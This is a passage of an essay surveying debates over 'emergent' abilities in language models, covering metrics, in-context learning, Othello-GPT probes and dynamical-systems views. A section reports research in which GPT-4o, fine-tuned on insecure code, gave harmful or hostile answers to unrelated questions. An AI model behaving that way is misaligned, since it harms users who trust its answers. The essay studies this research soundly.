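A different reply from Wei is that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit. Miranda answers that schools give partial credit to a pupil who forgets to carry a one, because nobody concludes from one slip that the pupil can't do mathematics.

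They are both right, but about different uses of a score. Partial credit helps a teacher or researcher see how close someone is to mastering a skill. A customer whose invoice total has a wrong digit gets no benefit from the correct ones. If users need a complete answer, the abrupt rise in exact match is a real change in how useful the model is to them, even if p rose smoothly.

Wei accepts that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it predicted a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence of this when he wrote. He also thinks that training models of more sizes wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who has only the flat part of a curve still can't tell where it will turn upwards. Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that a bigger test would reveal a slope in the flat part. They showed this for arithmetic, but did not use the slope to predict the score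 of a model they hadn't yet tested.

### Examples in the prompt

All the arithmetic experiments and most of the tests in the 2022 survey used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples. Lu and colleagues asked how much of the apparent ability depends on those examples. In-context learning is the term for picking up a task from examples in the prompt. They argue that if a model succeeds only with examples, its success is evidence of in-context learning and not of a separate new ability for each task.

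Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks to separate the effects of examples, instruction training and chain-of-thought prompting. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than random guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which mainly requires memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words, which requires a command of linguistic form.

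Models trained to follow instructions complicate this result, because they can solve a range of tasks without any examples. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) describes about 1,000 experiments in which Lu and colleagues compared the tasks that these models solved without examples with the tasks that models could solve from examples in the prompt. The two sets overlapped significantly. Lu and colleagues infer that instruction training lets a model use in-context learning when it is given a clear request instead of examples.

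*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) supports part of this view. It compared instruction-trained models with their base models and found similar limits on the tasks each could solve. This suggests that instruction training mostly makes existing abilities easier to use.

The overlap is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because two quite different mechanisms would both tend to succeed on the easier tasks. A failure without examples is also ambiguous. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question even if it has the skill to answer.

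Even if Lu and colleagues are right about the mechanism, scale still matters, because small models fail when given the same examples. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* argues that in-context learning grows more powerful as models grow, until it reaches a critical point at which it can solve a given task. This account is simpler because it replaces many separate abilities with one general ability, but it doesn't explain why that ability becomes sufficient for a particular task at one model size and not at another. An ability that works only with examples also counts as emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires only that smaller models lack it.

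The public claims again went beyond the experiments. The University of Bath's press release *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) calls language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and says they are highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. In the same release, Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, says more cautiously that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all."

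A test of four existing model families could not show what later models would do. Berti and colleagues point to OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of doctoral-level science questions. The scores of o3 and similar models are strong evidence against the press release's forecast. They don't overturn the findings about GPT-3 and its contemporaries, because developers gave the newer models further training in reasoning, by reinforcement learning.

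## The view that emergence requires a simpler description that still predicts

So far the dispute has been about whether scores jump, and whether the model or the metric is responsible. Krakauer and colleagues think that scores can't be used to determine whether an ability is emergent, however sudden or surprising the ability is. They would reserve the word for cases where a model succeeds at a task and has formed internal summary variables that explain its success. Someone who knew the values of those variables should be able to predict what the model will do without tracking its activations, the many intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token.

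To show that three-digit addition is emergent under this view, researchers would have to look inside the larger model and find a few quantities, such as ones that track the digits and the carries. They would also have to show that these quantities determine the model's answer regardless of what else happens in the network. A model that had learned thousands of unrelated rules, each covering a few sums, might score just as well without its addition being emergent.

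*What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2026) defines emergence in much the same way. Its standard example is temperature, an average over particles that becomes sharply defined only when there are very many of them. Rizi also calls the arithmetic of large language models a "digital analogue" of temperature, because it appears only at sufficient scale. This comparison is premature by his own definition, because he names no summary variable for arithmetic comparable to average energy for a gas.

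### Five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that emergence typically requires "at least some" of them. Scaling means that adding more of the same components produces a new internal organisation that has a short description of its own. Criticality means that this reorganisation is rapid or discontinuous. Compression means that the system uses condensed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently. A novel basis is a new, small set of internal elements that the system combines to encode regularities. Generalisation means that the system can use what it learned on one task for others.

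The phrase "at least some" is loose for a proposal meant to make a term more precise. But Krakauer and colleagues also require, as a minimum, that any claim of emergence identify a coarse-graining that shortens the description and still predicts. It makes most sense to treat this minimum as the test and the five conditions as kinds of evidence for it.

The test excludes some behaviours that researchers have proposed as examples of emergence. One is double descent, in which a network's error on fresh data falls as the network grows, then rises, then falls again. Krakauer and colleagues reject this example because ordinary linear regression can produce the same curve without any new internal organisation.

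### Why training makes the claim harder to establish

Quartz is piezoelectric, meaning it produces a voltage under pressure. This property comes from the way large numbers of silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed or selected the atoms to have it. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because complex behaviour comes out of simple parts with simple interactions. They use "knowledge-in" emergence for systems such as brains, economies and language models, where much of the structure comes from a complex environment.

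Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. In a flock, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group. Evolution shaped these habits, but an observer can describe how the flock moves around obstacles without following every bird.

In a language model, however, training adjusts every parameter separately, so an ability may come directly from the training text. Krakauer and colleagues compare this to ordinary software. A program may do nothing useful until its programmer adds the final loop, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that jump in performance emergent. In the extreme case, a network could represent every detail of its training data internally without summarising any of it. From outside, it might behave just like a network that had formed a summary, so they insist on evidence from inside the model.

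They are right that a jump in performance isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Still, training on text specifies only which tokens the model should predict, not how to compute them. Finding that the network uses a compact method for adding would therefore be a discovery about the network, even if the training text is full of correct sums.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers have mostly classified emergence by how far someone could deduce the whole from the parts. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level. Bedau (2002) observes in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that most of the current interest in strong emergence comes from the problem of consciousness. A language model's outputs are not strongly emergent, because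 anyone with the parameters, the prompt and the random draws could compute every token by hand, given enough time.

Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the lower-level principles. Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the facts about the parts, but only by simulating the system step by step. His definition doesn't depend on what an observer expects.

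Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has only five live cells. It grows, scatters debris and throws off smaller patterns before settling down after 1,103 steps. Bedau says the only way to find this out is to run the game. In a simpler game, where a dead cell comes alive next to any live one and then never dies, anyone can predict that life will spread outwards in a growing square.

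This definition doesn't help much with language models, because nobody knows a general way to get a model's output faster than by running the model. That is true of small models that fail at addition as well as large ones that succeed. Bedau also makes weak emergence depend on whether a shortcut exists, regardless of whether anyone has found it, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that a behaviour is emergent. The statistician Cosma Shalizi similarly writes in his notebook *Emergent Properties* that we can know we are unable to predict something with our present abilities, but we can't know that it is unpredictable.

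In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) first shows how easy it is to overlook a shortcut. If every bacterium in a dish divides once per generation, counting each new bacterium separately takes more than a million additions to reach the twentieth generation, while doubling the total takes twenty steps. He then argues that even where no shortcut exists, this rules out only prediction to the highest standard, for every case or with perfect precision. Defenders of Bedau's definition who insist on that standard must count practically everything in nature as emergent, but if they relax it, the lack of a shortcut no longer guarantees that anything is unpredictable.

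Bedau discusses two variants of the Game of Life. When birth and survival both require exactly three live neighbours, nearly everything dies out, leaving a few still or blinking patterns. When both require exactly two, a disorderly mass of live cells spreads from almost any start. An observer can't tell whether a particular cell in that mass will be alive at step 100 without running the game, but can predict that the mass will have grown. Krakauer and colleagues would look for emergence in that easier prediction about the whole mass, whereas Bedau defines emergence by where prediction becomes hard.

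### When a summary predicts

A small example shows when a summary can predict a system's behaviour. Suppose a system is always in one of four states, two labelled A and two labelled B, and moves between them with the probabilities in this table. The last two columns give the total probability of moving to an A state and to a B state.

| From | To A1 | To A2 | To B1 | To B2 | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
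| A1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This is a Markov chain, which means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. An observer who can tell A from B, but not A1 from A2 or B1 from B2, can forecast the letters as well as one who sees the exact state. The letters follow an exact rule of their own, in which A stays A with probability 0.8 and B stays B with probability 0.7. The chance that a system in A is in A again two steps later is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.70, and the full table gives the same answer.

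If the second row is changed to 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, a system in A1 still stays in A with probability 0.8, but a system in A2 does so with probability 0.4. An observer who sees only "A" can no longer give the right odds. The long-run average chance of staying is 0.67, which is wrong for both states. Remembering the previous letter would improve the prediction slightly, since the chance of staying is 0.69 if the system has just arrived from B and 0.66 if it was already in A. The sequence of letters is therefore not a Markov chain, and most ways of grouping a Markov chain's states have the same result.

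An exact rule isn't sufficient, though. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, point out that one could lump all the states of a system into a single one and predict that the system will stay there. The prediction never fails and is worthless. They therefore measure how much a description predicts relative to how much information it carries:

efficiency = E / C

This definition of emergence uses causal states. Two histories of a system belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. The statistical complexity, C, is the average number of bits needed to record which causal state the system is in. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each causal state. The predictive information, E, is the number of bits that the past provides about the future. For a Markov chain whose transition matrix has no two identical rows,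 each state is its own causal state and E = C − h, where h is the average uncertainty about the next state given the present one. One description emerges from another if it is a coarse-graining of the other and has a higher efficiency, E/C.

Shalizi and Moore apply this to a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure. Describing every molecule takes an enormous amount of information, and only half of it helps predict the gas's state a billionth of a second later. Describing the gas's total internal energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of those help predict its value a thousandth of a second later. A smaller share of the molecular information is predictive even though the molecular forecast covers a much shorter time, which should make it easier.

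The table compares the argon with the original four-state chain and with a second chain whose rows are (0.45, 0.35, 0.1, 0.1), (0.35, 0.45, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.45, 0.35) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.35, 0.45).

| System | Description | C (bits) | E (bits) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | every molecule | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.5 |
| Argon | internal energy | 33.3 | 28.9 | 0.87 |
| Original chain | four states | 1.94 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
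| Original chain | A or B | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Second chain | four states | 2 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Second chain | A or B | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The original chain fails the test, even though its letters follow an exact rule. Grouping the states into letters halves the information in the state but loses 61% of the predictive information, because the next step depends a good deal on whether the system is in A1 or A2. In the second chain, the next step hardly depends on that difference, so grouping keeps 97% of the predictive information while still halving the information in the state. The letters therefore emerge from the four states in Shalizi and Moore's sense. Shalizi and Moore report that coarse descriptions are sometimes less efficient than detailed ones, which a colleague calls "submergence".

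### Othello-GPT

The best-studied attempt to find such a summary inside a language model uses the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line and flip it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares in the order of play, such as A4 or H6, with no information about the rules, the shape of the board or which discs had flipped.

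The network's preferred next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. It could not have avoided illegal moves by memorising games, because the error rate was only 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, they trained probes, which are small separate programs that predict each square's contents from the network's activations. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information came from the network's training and not from the probe itself.

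A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells the Othello result as a story in which someone hears legal moves called out and then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current board. The match alone doesn't show that the caller consults the grid. To test that, one could swap a seed for one of the other kind and listen for a change in the next call.

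Li and colleagues did the equivalent by picking a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusting the activations until the probe detected a black disc there. They had to repeat the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier activations that still reflect the real board. The network's predictions changed to match the moves that would be legal on the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the board representation has a causal role.

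Later work strengthened the case. Li and colleagues had tried to identify black and white discs with linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations. The error rate never fell below 20%, so they inferred that the representation had no simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes work when the squares are labelled this way, and researchers can change the network's moves by adding a vector to its activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features.

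Krakauer and colleagues regard Othello-GPT as a possible example of emergence through compression. They are not convinced, partly because they see "only weak evidence" that the board representation is responsible for the legal moves. That seems too harsh, given that two groups using different methods changed the network's moves by editing the representation.

The other reason is a study claiming that the network's internal model amounts to a large "bag of heuristics", or many narrow rules that each cover a few situations. One such rule might be that if a certain square was just played and the square beside it was occupied, then a particular disc has flipped. The linear study hints at similar untidiness, suggesting that the network may have several separate mechanisms for finding legal moves near the end of the game.

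If the claim is right, the network computes the board in a messy way, but the board can still be a good summary once it has been computed. The motion of gas molecules is also messy, and pressure is useful because an engineer can ignore that motion. The heuristics would matter more for generalisation, because a network that relied on many narrow rules should make more mistakes in unusual positions, where fewer of the rules apply.

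The edits don't show whether the board is a *complete* summary of what the network uses. Games can reach the same position by different moves, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. If the summary is complete, the network should assign the same probabilities to the next move in all of these games, just as A1 and A2 gave the same odds in the original chain. The tiny error rate shows that the network's top choice is nearly always legal, however the position was reached, but the rest of the probabilities could still depend on the earlier moves.

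### How far the test reaches

Othello-GPT also shows how much this view differs from the standard one. Li and colleagues did not compare small networks with large ones, so their result does not show whether the ability is emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense. GPT-3's jump in addition performance is emergent in that sense, but it has no known underlying summary variable.

Krakauer and colleagues are also stricter with Othello-GPT than with their other examples. They accept that unemployment levels, interest rates and stock prices support useful though imperfect theories of the economy. If a summary that gives poor warning of recessions is good enough, it is hard to see why a board state that researchers can read from the model with 98% accuracy, and edit with the expected effect, is not. Under a fair standard, emergence would come in degrees, depending on how much of the model's behaviour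 the summary predicts.

Shalizi and Moore's ratio makes emergence a matter of degree, but on its own it counts too many things as emergent. Suppose a language model draws its tokens at random, and someone records only whether the text so far has an odd or even number of tokens. This record is a coarse-graining of the text. It takes one bit and always alternates, so it predicts its own future with an efficiency of 1, the highest possible. Nobody would call it an emergent ability, so the ratio also needs Krakauer and colleagues' requirement that the summary explain success at a task.

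Calculating the ratio for a large model is infeasible because there are too many possible texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token texts, and models process texts of many thousands of tokens. Researchers can look for particular summaries instead. With Othello they knew what to look for because the game has a board, but nobody has a list of the summary variables for writing a contract or debugging a program, and Rizi says there is no universal recipe for finding the right ones. Krakauer and colleagues themselves quote researchers at Anthropic who found that they could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully only with an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

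Failing to find a simpler description is weak evidence that none exists. Li and colleagues used linear probes to look for a simple code and missed it because they had labelled the discs by colour. Researchers can therefore confirm that a large model's ability is emergent in this sense by finding the simpler description, but they can hardly show that it isn't. Evidence that a network reorganises internally during training may help by suggesting where to look.

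The test has little to do with Ganguli and colleagues' worry that a harmful ability might appear in a large model without warning. A model that broke into computers using ten thousand narrow tricks would do as much damage as one that used a general method. Where a simpler description does exist, it could still help with safety by giving developers something to monitor or edit, as with the Othello board, and a reason to expect the ability to carry over to unfamiliar cases.

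Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They define intelligence as doing more with less, by solving many problems quickly with a few ideas that are easy to modify and reuse. They describe an experiment in which monkeys and humans learned pairs of symbols whose meaning depended on a hidden context. Both could learn the structure through long trial and error, but humans could also learn it within minutes from spoken instructions. Krakauer and colleagues think that language models have yet to show this kind of intelligence, and they compare the models to calculators, which have capabilities but can't draw analogies between those capabilities. They still expect many of the models' capabilities to exceed those of humans, as a calculator's already do.

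## The view that "emergent" explains nothing, and what loose use costs

Krakauer and colleagues want to keep the word "emergent" for cases where someone has found a simpler description that predicts the system's behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, had already complained in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that people use the word when they have found no description.

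He starts from a common definition of emergence, in which a system's high-level behaviour arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. Taken literally, this definition covers everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent explains no more than saying it is not a quark.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that someone who hears that intelligence is emergent can predict nothing new about how minds behave, yet may feel they have an answer. He puts the word in the same class as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

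He accepts the verb "emerges" in a claim like "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms", because quantum electrodynamics is a detailed model of those interactions that people can judge on its merits. He objects to treating the noun "emergence" as an explanation in itself, as if calling gravity "an arising phenomenon" explained why things fall.

### Deleting the word

Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether the meaning changes. In one of his examples, human intelligence is "an emergent product of neurons firing" before the deletion and "a product of neurons firing" after it, and he thinks the reader loses nothing. He also suggests replacing "emergent" with "magical" and checking whether the new sentence fits the same outcomes.

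Two sentences about language models give different results:

- "Three-digit addition is an emergent ability of the GPT-3 models."
- "GPT-3's ability to write poems is an emergent result of training on huge amounts of text."

If the writer of the first sentence is using Wei and colleagues' definition, deleting "emergent" removes the information that the smaller GPT-3 models can't do such sums. A reader could check that by giving sums to a smaller model. Deleting "emergent" from the second sentence leaves "GPT-3's ability to write poems is a result of training on huge amounts of text", which is just as informative.

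Even the first sentence is acceptable only as a description. If someone asks why the model with 175 billion parameters can add when the smaller ones can't, "because addition is emergent" just repeats the question. The word is little help with prediction either. It implies that a new GPT-3 model with 4 billion parameters would also fail, but anyone who had seen the published scores would already expect that.

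The result also depends on the definition. A reader who takes "emergent" to mean "surprising" would lose different information when the word is deleted. The same test applies to any borrowed technical term, including "attractor".

### What the word rules out

Several readers of the essay replied that "emergent" excludes central design. Someone who calls market prices emergent denies that a planner set them. People once thought the queen ran a bee colony, and they learned something when they found that much of its activity comes from the other bees.

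This is true of every language model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on emergent abilities that nobody programs a model with facts such as "apples grow on trees". People can explain a car by studying its parts because those parts were designed to work together, but nobody designed a network's parameters that way. CSET therefore concludes that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense. The word then distinguishes networks from cars, but not addition from spelling or a large model from a small one, so the complaint about quarks still applies in a milder form.

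Other readers said "emergent" marks a class of explanations. A traffic jam may be caused by a crash that has closed five lanes, or by many drivers each braking a little too hard. Anyone who knows that the jam is emergent can stop looking for a crash.

The fullest version of this reply is DragonGod's post on the forum LessWrong, *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, which compares "emergent" to "recursive". A recursive algorithm solves a problem by applying itself to other instances of that problem. Knowing that the sorting algorithm quicksort is recursive isn't enough to write it, but it leaves far fewer algorithms to search through. DragonGod adds that claims of emergence are testable. If consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, no single neuron is conscious to any degree, so finding a conscious neuron would refute the claim.

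A commenter on the post objected that by this definition, weighing more than a kilogram is also an emergent property of the brain, since no neuron weighs that much. The same objection applies to language models. No single parameter can add, but no single transistor in a pocket calculator can either, so the calculator's addition would also count as emergent. The comparison with recursion also fails, because "recursive" names a specific mechanism and a programmer can look for the line where the algorithm calls itself, while "emergent" means only that the parts interact somehow.

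In *A better way of thinking about emergence*, Petter Holme proposes treating emergence as a form of explanation that complements causation. Causes explain events at one level, while emergence explains a large-scale pattern by what happens at a lower level. In his example, a model of individual starlings reproduces a flock's motion and changes in density. This is a good use of the word, but the explanation comes entirely from the model of the birds. Holme more or less agrees, since he says that any profundity lies in the specific mechanism, as it does with causation, so on his account calling a pattern emergent is about as informative as saying that an event has a cause.

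A different reply is that some descriptions of emergence are quantitative. One reader proposed calling a system made of n identical parts emergent if

K(M′) ≪ n·K(C)

where C is one part, M′ is a good approximation of the whole system, and K is the length of the shortest program that can produce a full description of something. A glass of water is the kind of system the reader had in mind.

As it stands, the formula counts far too many things as emergent. Suppose that one brick takes 1,000 bits to describe and a stack contains a million of them, so the right-hand side is a billion bits. A program could describe the brick once and add an instruction to repeat it a million times, and the number a million takes only about 20 bits to write. The stack therefore counts as emergent, though nothing interesting has happened.

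The stricter scientific definition in the last section fixes this by also requiring the short description to predict how the system behaves. This answers Yudkowsky's charge, because someone who knows the values of the summary variables can make predictions with them, but it does so by supplying the specific model he asked for. The replies about central design and classes of explanation show that he went too far in claiming that the word conveys nothing, but not that "emergent" explains why one model can add and another can't.

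Another commenter on DragonGod's post quotes Yudkowsky's answer to his critics, which was that each of them defended the word with a different meaning. That is a good reason for writers to say which meaning they have in mind, but not to give up the word. People also disagree about what "intelligence" means, and it is still a useful concept.

### Five senses in AI writing

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, count at least four uses of "emergent properties" in research on language models, and two of them are opposites. Some researchers use the term for anything a model does without explicit training. Others use it for what the model learned from its training text, which Rogers and Luccioni propose calling "learned" instead. The other two are Wei and colleagues' definition and the narrower one in Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, which requires a sharp and unpredictable change.

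Berti and colleagues also apply the word to groups of agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Their examples include conventions that arise spontaneously in a group and changes that a minority of its members cause.

Leaving aside "learned" and the stricter scientific definition, that makes five main senses, counting surprise separately.

| Sense of "emergent" | What the claim is about | What would count against it |
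|---|---|---|
| Only in large models | Models of different sizes | A small model of the same kind with the ability |
| Sudden | The shape of a curve | Intermediate sizes, or a finer metric, that fill in the gap |
| Not trained for | The training data and objective | Examples of the task in the training data |
| Surprising | What people expected | A correct forecast from before the result |
| Arising between agents | A group of models | One agent doing the same thing alone |

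Evidence for one row usually isn't evidence for another. CSET observes that professional basketball players have skills they lacked at age five. By analogy with Wei and colleagues' formal definition, those skills are emergent, even though they came from years of small improvements. An ability can also surprise people just because nobody had tested for it.

People disagree about what "emergent" means more than Berti and colleagues suggest when they say that the definitions in their survey differ less over what emergence is than over where to look for it. Some people use the word for results that surprised their discoverers, but no study of the model could settle whether someone was surprised. Berti and colleagues themselves use more than one standard. They review the literature on emergent abilities as Wei and colleagues define them, then adopt the stricter scientific definition for judging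 them, and acknowledge that researchers haven't tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list against it.

"Not trained for" is the hardest of the five to define. It could mean that the developers didn't know the training data contained examples of the task. In that case, Rogers and Luccioni remark, training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". For example, it is unsurprising that ChatGPT can produce plausible chess moves, many of them illegal, given how many chess transcripts are online.

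"Emergent" could also mean that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the task. Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence that any ability meets this condition, because nobody has a method for finding all the text that might have contributed to a given output. Newly written test questions don't solve the problem, since they may closely resemble text in the training data. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmark's own training set, even though those sets are tiny compared with a language model's training data.

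This argument shows that the claim is unproven, not that it is false. Proving that a particular ability did come from similar text would require the same missing method. GPT-3's arithmetic is an intermediate case. Few of the test sums were in its training text, but other sums were, so it had examples from which to learn addition.

### The name "emergent misalignment"

The word has since become part of the name of a well-known result. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o, after further training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. They explain that "emergent" describes new, unexpected behaviours found only in sufficiently large or capable models.

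The name is older than that explanation. Simon Willison (2025) quotes the February 2025 abstract that introduced it, where "emergent misalignment" simply means broad misalignment produced by training on a narrow task.

*Nature* published the 2026 paper with its peer reviews. One referee called the name "hype" and suggested something like "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead. Betley and colleagues first replied that other papers already used the name, so changing it would be impractical. The referee objected again, citing Krakauer and colleagues on the misuse of complex-systems terms. Betley and colleagues then defended the name with Wei and colleagues' definition.

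The evidence fits that definition only loosely. Betley and colleagues found almost no misalignment of this kind in weaker models and a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1. But their reply to the referee mentions a study that found the effect in chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, at rates that rose with size in two of the three model families. An effect already present at half a billion parameters isn't absent from small models, and a gradual rise with size would make it easier to predict by extrapolation.

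In their supplementary notes, Betley and colleagues concede that it is hard to show that weak models are incapable of the behaviour. They also write that, as far as they know, nobody had predicted it. The best-supported sense of "emergent" here is therefore "surprising".

None of these senses explains the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has broad consequences. Each proposed explanation rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test one against another.

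A 2026 Nature Asia press release about the paper repeats the name and says that narrow changes can cause "unexpected misalignment across unrelated tasks". Here "emergent" means "surprising", and the claim would be just as true if small models behaved as badly as large ones. A developer who read "emergent" in Wei and colleagues' sense could wrongly conclude that a small model is safe to train on flawed data.

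### Changing the sense halfway through an argument

Using "emergent" loosely does the most damage when someone gives evidence for one sense of the word and draws a conclusion that needs another. One alarming argument of this kind is that language models acquire abilities nobody trained them for, so nobody can predict what they will be able to do, so nobody can govern them.

The premise is often true, at least if it means that the developers didn't set out to teach the ability. But an unintended ability can still be predictable. Anyone who knew about the chess transcripts could have predicted that ChatGPT would produce chess moves, whether or not its developers wanted it to. And a developer who can't predict what a model will do can still govern it by testing it once it exists, limiting who may use it or deciding not to release it.

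Some journalists have gone further and said that models teach themselves, which is not part of any scientific definition of emergence. CSET cites a voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes* saying that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have."

Rogers and Luccioni warn that developers who believe abilities simply emerge may decide that they can't, or needn't, specify which uses of a model are safe. The developers may then release the model without good evidence of how it performs, especially for groups under-represented in its training data.

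The opposite, reassuring argument is that the jumps are artefacts of the metric, so emergence isn't real and there are no surprises ahead. The science committee of the US House of Representatives took a step towards this argument in a December 2023 letter to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to CSET, the committee wrote that Schaeffer and colleagues' paper had led to Wei and colleagues' survey being "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis."

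That claim depends on taking "emergent" to mean "sudden", and even then it is stronger than what Schaeffer and colleagues claimed. Their results don't affect the sense in which an ability is emergent if it appears only in large models.

A legislature's main concern is whether it will be surprised, and a smooth metric helps with that only if somebody finds the right one in time. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment on biological weapons. Groups of researchers, some with access to a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for an attack. The models of the time didn't seem to help. There may be a smooth metric that could predict when a later model would start to help, but CSET expects developing it would not be straightforward.

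A model's performance can improve after training, too. Chain-of-thought prompting made existing models much better at mathematics without any further training, so earlier tests had underestimated them. Good tests can also arrive late. Researchers needed almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run trials of its usefulness for biological weapons, while the public was already using the model.

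## The view that language models are best described as dynamical systems

Researchers who treat language models as dynamical systems hope to supply the specific model that Yudkowsky asked for. They would specify a state, the rule that changes it and the attractors the rule leads to, instead of saying that an ability emerged.

The best argument for this view is that a language model literally is a dynamical system. Someone who models a flock or a market this way has to guess the rule it follows, but a language model's rule is a program, and using the model means applying that program over and over. Farid adds that researchers can study a trained model in ways they can't study a ship in a storm: they can run it millions of times, read every number inside it and calculate exactly how a small change to one number affects the rest.

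Mathematicians and engineers have also studied dynamical systems for more than a century. They know how a resting state becomes unstable, how long noise takes to push a system out of a stable state, and how to tell periodic motion from chaos. If this knowledge carries over to language models, researchers could calculate where a model's behaviour will change before they see it happen. Farid hopes researchers can use it to describe, explain and eventually fix what language models do, but concedes that it hasn't yet solved any open problems about them.

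### The three maps

Inside the model, each token of the input becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it:

x^(l+1) = x^l + f^l(x^l)

The state x^l is the set of vectors after layer l, one for each token. The update f^l uses attention to mix information from earlier tokens into each vector, then applies a small network to each vector separately. An attractor would be an arrangement of vectors that the states from many different prompts approach as they pass through the layers, and that they return to after a small disturbance.

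In training, the state is the full list of parameters, θ:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·∇L(θ(t))

Here ∇L, the gradient, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, and η is the step size. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of text, so the state's path is partly random. They often use Adam, which rescales each step using running averages of past gradients, so the full state also includes those averages. An attractor would be a set of parameter values that training approaches from many starting values, such as the bottom of a valley in the loss or a cycle around it.

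In generation, the state is the text so far. The model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z_v, and the program draws the next token with probability

p(v) = e^(z_v/T) / Σ e^(z_w/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens w and T is the sampling temperature. This formula is the softmax. The program then adds the chosen token to the text, which gives the next state. If only two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by 1, the better one has a probability of 62% at T = 2, 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. Temperature therefore controls how much noise drives the system. An attractor would be a pattern that the text falls into from many prompts and rarely leaves, such as a sentence that repeats.

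One of the view's most impressive results comes from the training map. Suppose the loss has curvature λ near the bottom of a valley and the step size is η. Each training step then multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the valley is stable only if λ is less than 2/η. (The toy loss with two valleys has λ = 2 at the bottom of each, so they become unstable at a step size of 1.) In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that when neural networks train on all their data at every step, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and hovers there while the loss keeps falling.

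Farid tested this on a one-layer language model with 56 step sizes and three seeds. In the 144 runs that didn't diverge, the final curvature was typically 7% above 2/η and never more than 21% above it, although the step sizes covered a hundredfold range. This is good evidence for the view, because the formula has no constants to adjust. The model was tiny, though, and the formula describes the shape of the loss around the parameters, not when a model will learn to add.

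### Farid's dictionary

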